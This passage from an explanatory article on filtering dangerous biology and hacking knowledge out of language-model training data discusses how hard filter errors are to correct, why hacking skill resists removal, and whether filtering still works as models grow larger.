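A mistake in a training filter is also hard to correct. Anthropic could loosen its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 by rewriting the rules, without training a new Claude. But a developer that filtered out too much text has to train the model further on it, and one that filtered out too little may have to retrain from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues mention that developers might avoid this problem by confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. They could then remove that part from the public version and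 keep a complete version for trusted users.

### Hacking and larger models

None of these five studies tried to filter out hacking skill, which would probably be much harder to remove than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It works poorly for general tendencies, and models trained without toxic text can still produce it. Hacking depends partly on precise knowledge, such as the details of known flaws. But finding a new flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and a model acquires this from ordinary code, manuals and discussions of bugs. Removing all of that would leave a model unable to program, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

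The other large uncertainty is how well filtering works on much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all found that their methods became more effective as models grew, but none of them tested models with more than 3 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, in proportion to their original training, to regain the missing knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

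Filtering may also work less well in the largest models, because they are better at inferring unstated facts from hints, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities, and they train on far more text. If a very large collection contained a million dangerous documents and a filter caught 98% of them, the model would still read 20,000 during its original training, nearly as many as the roughly 24,000 papers with which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge.
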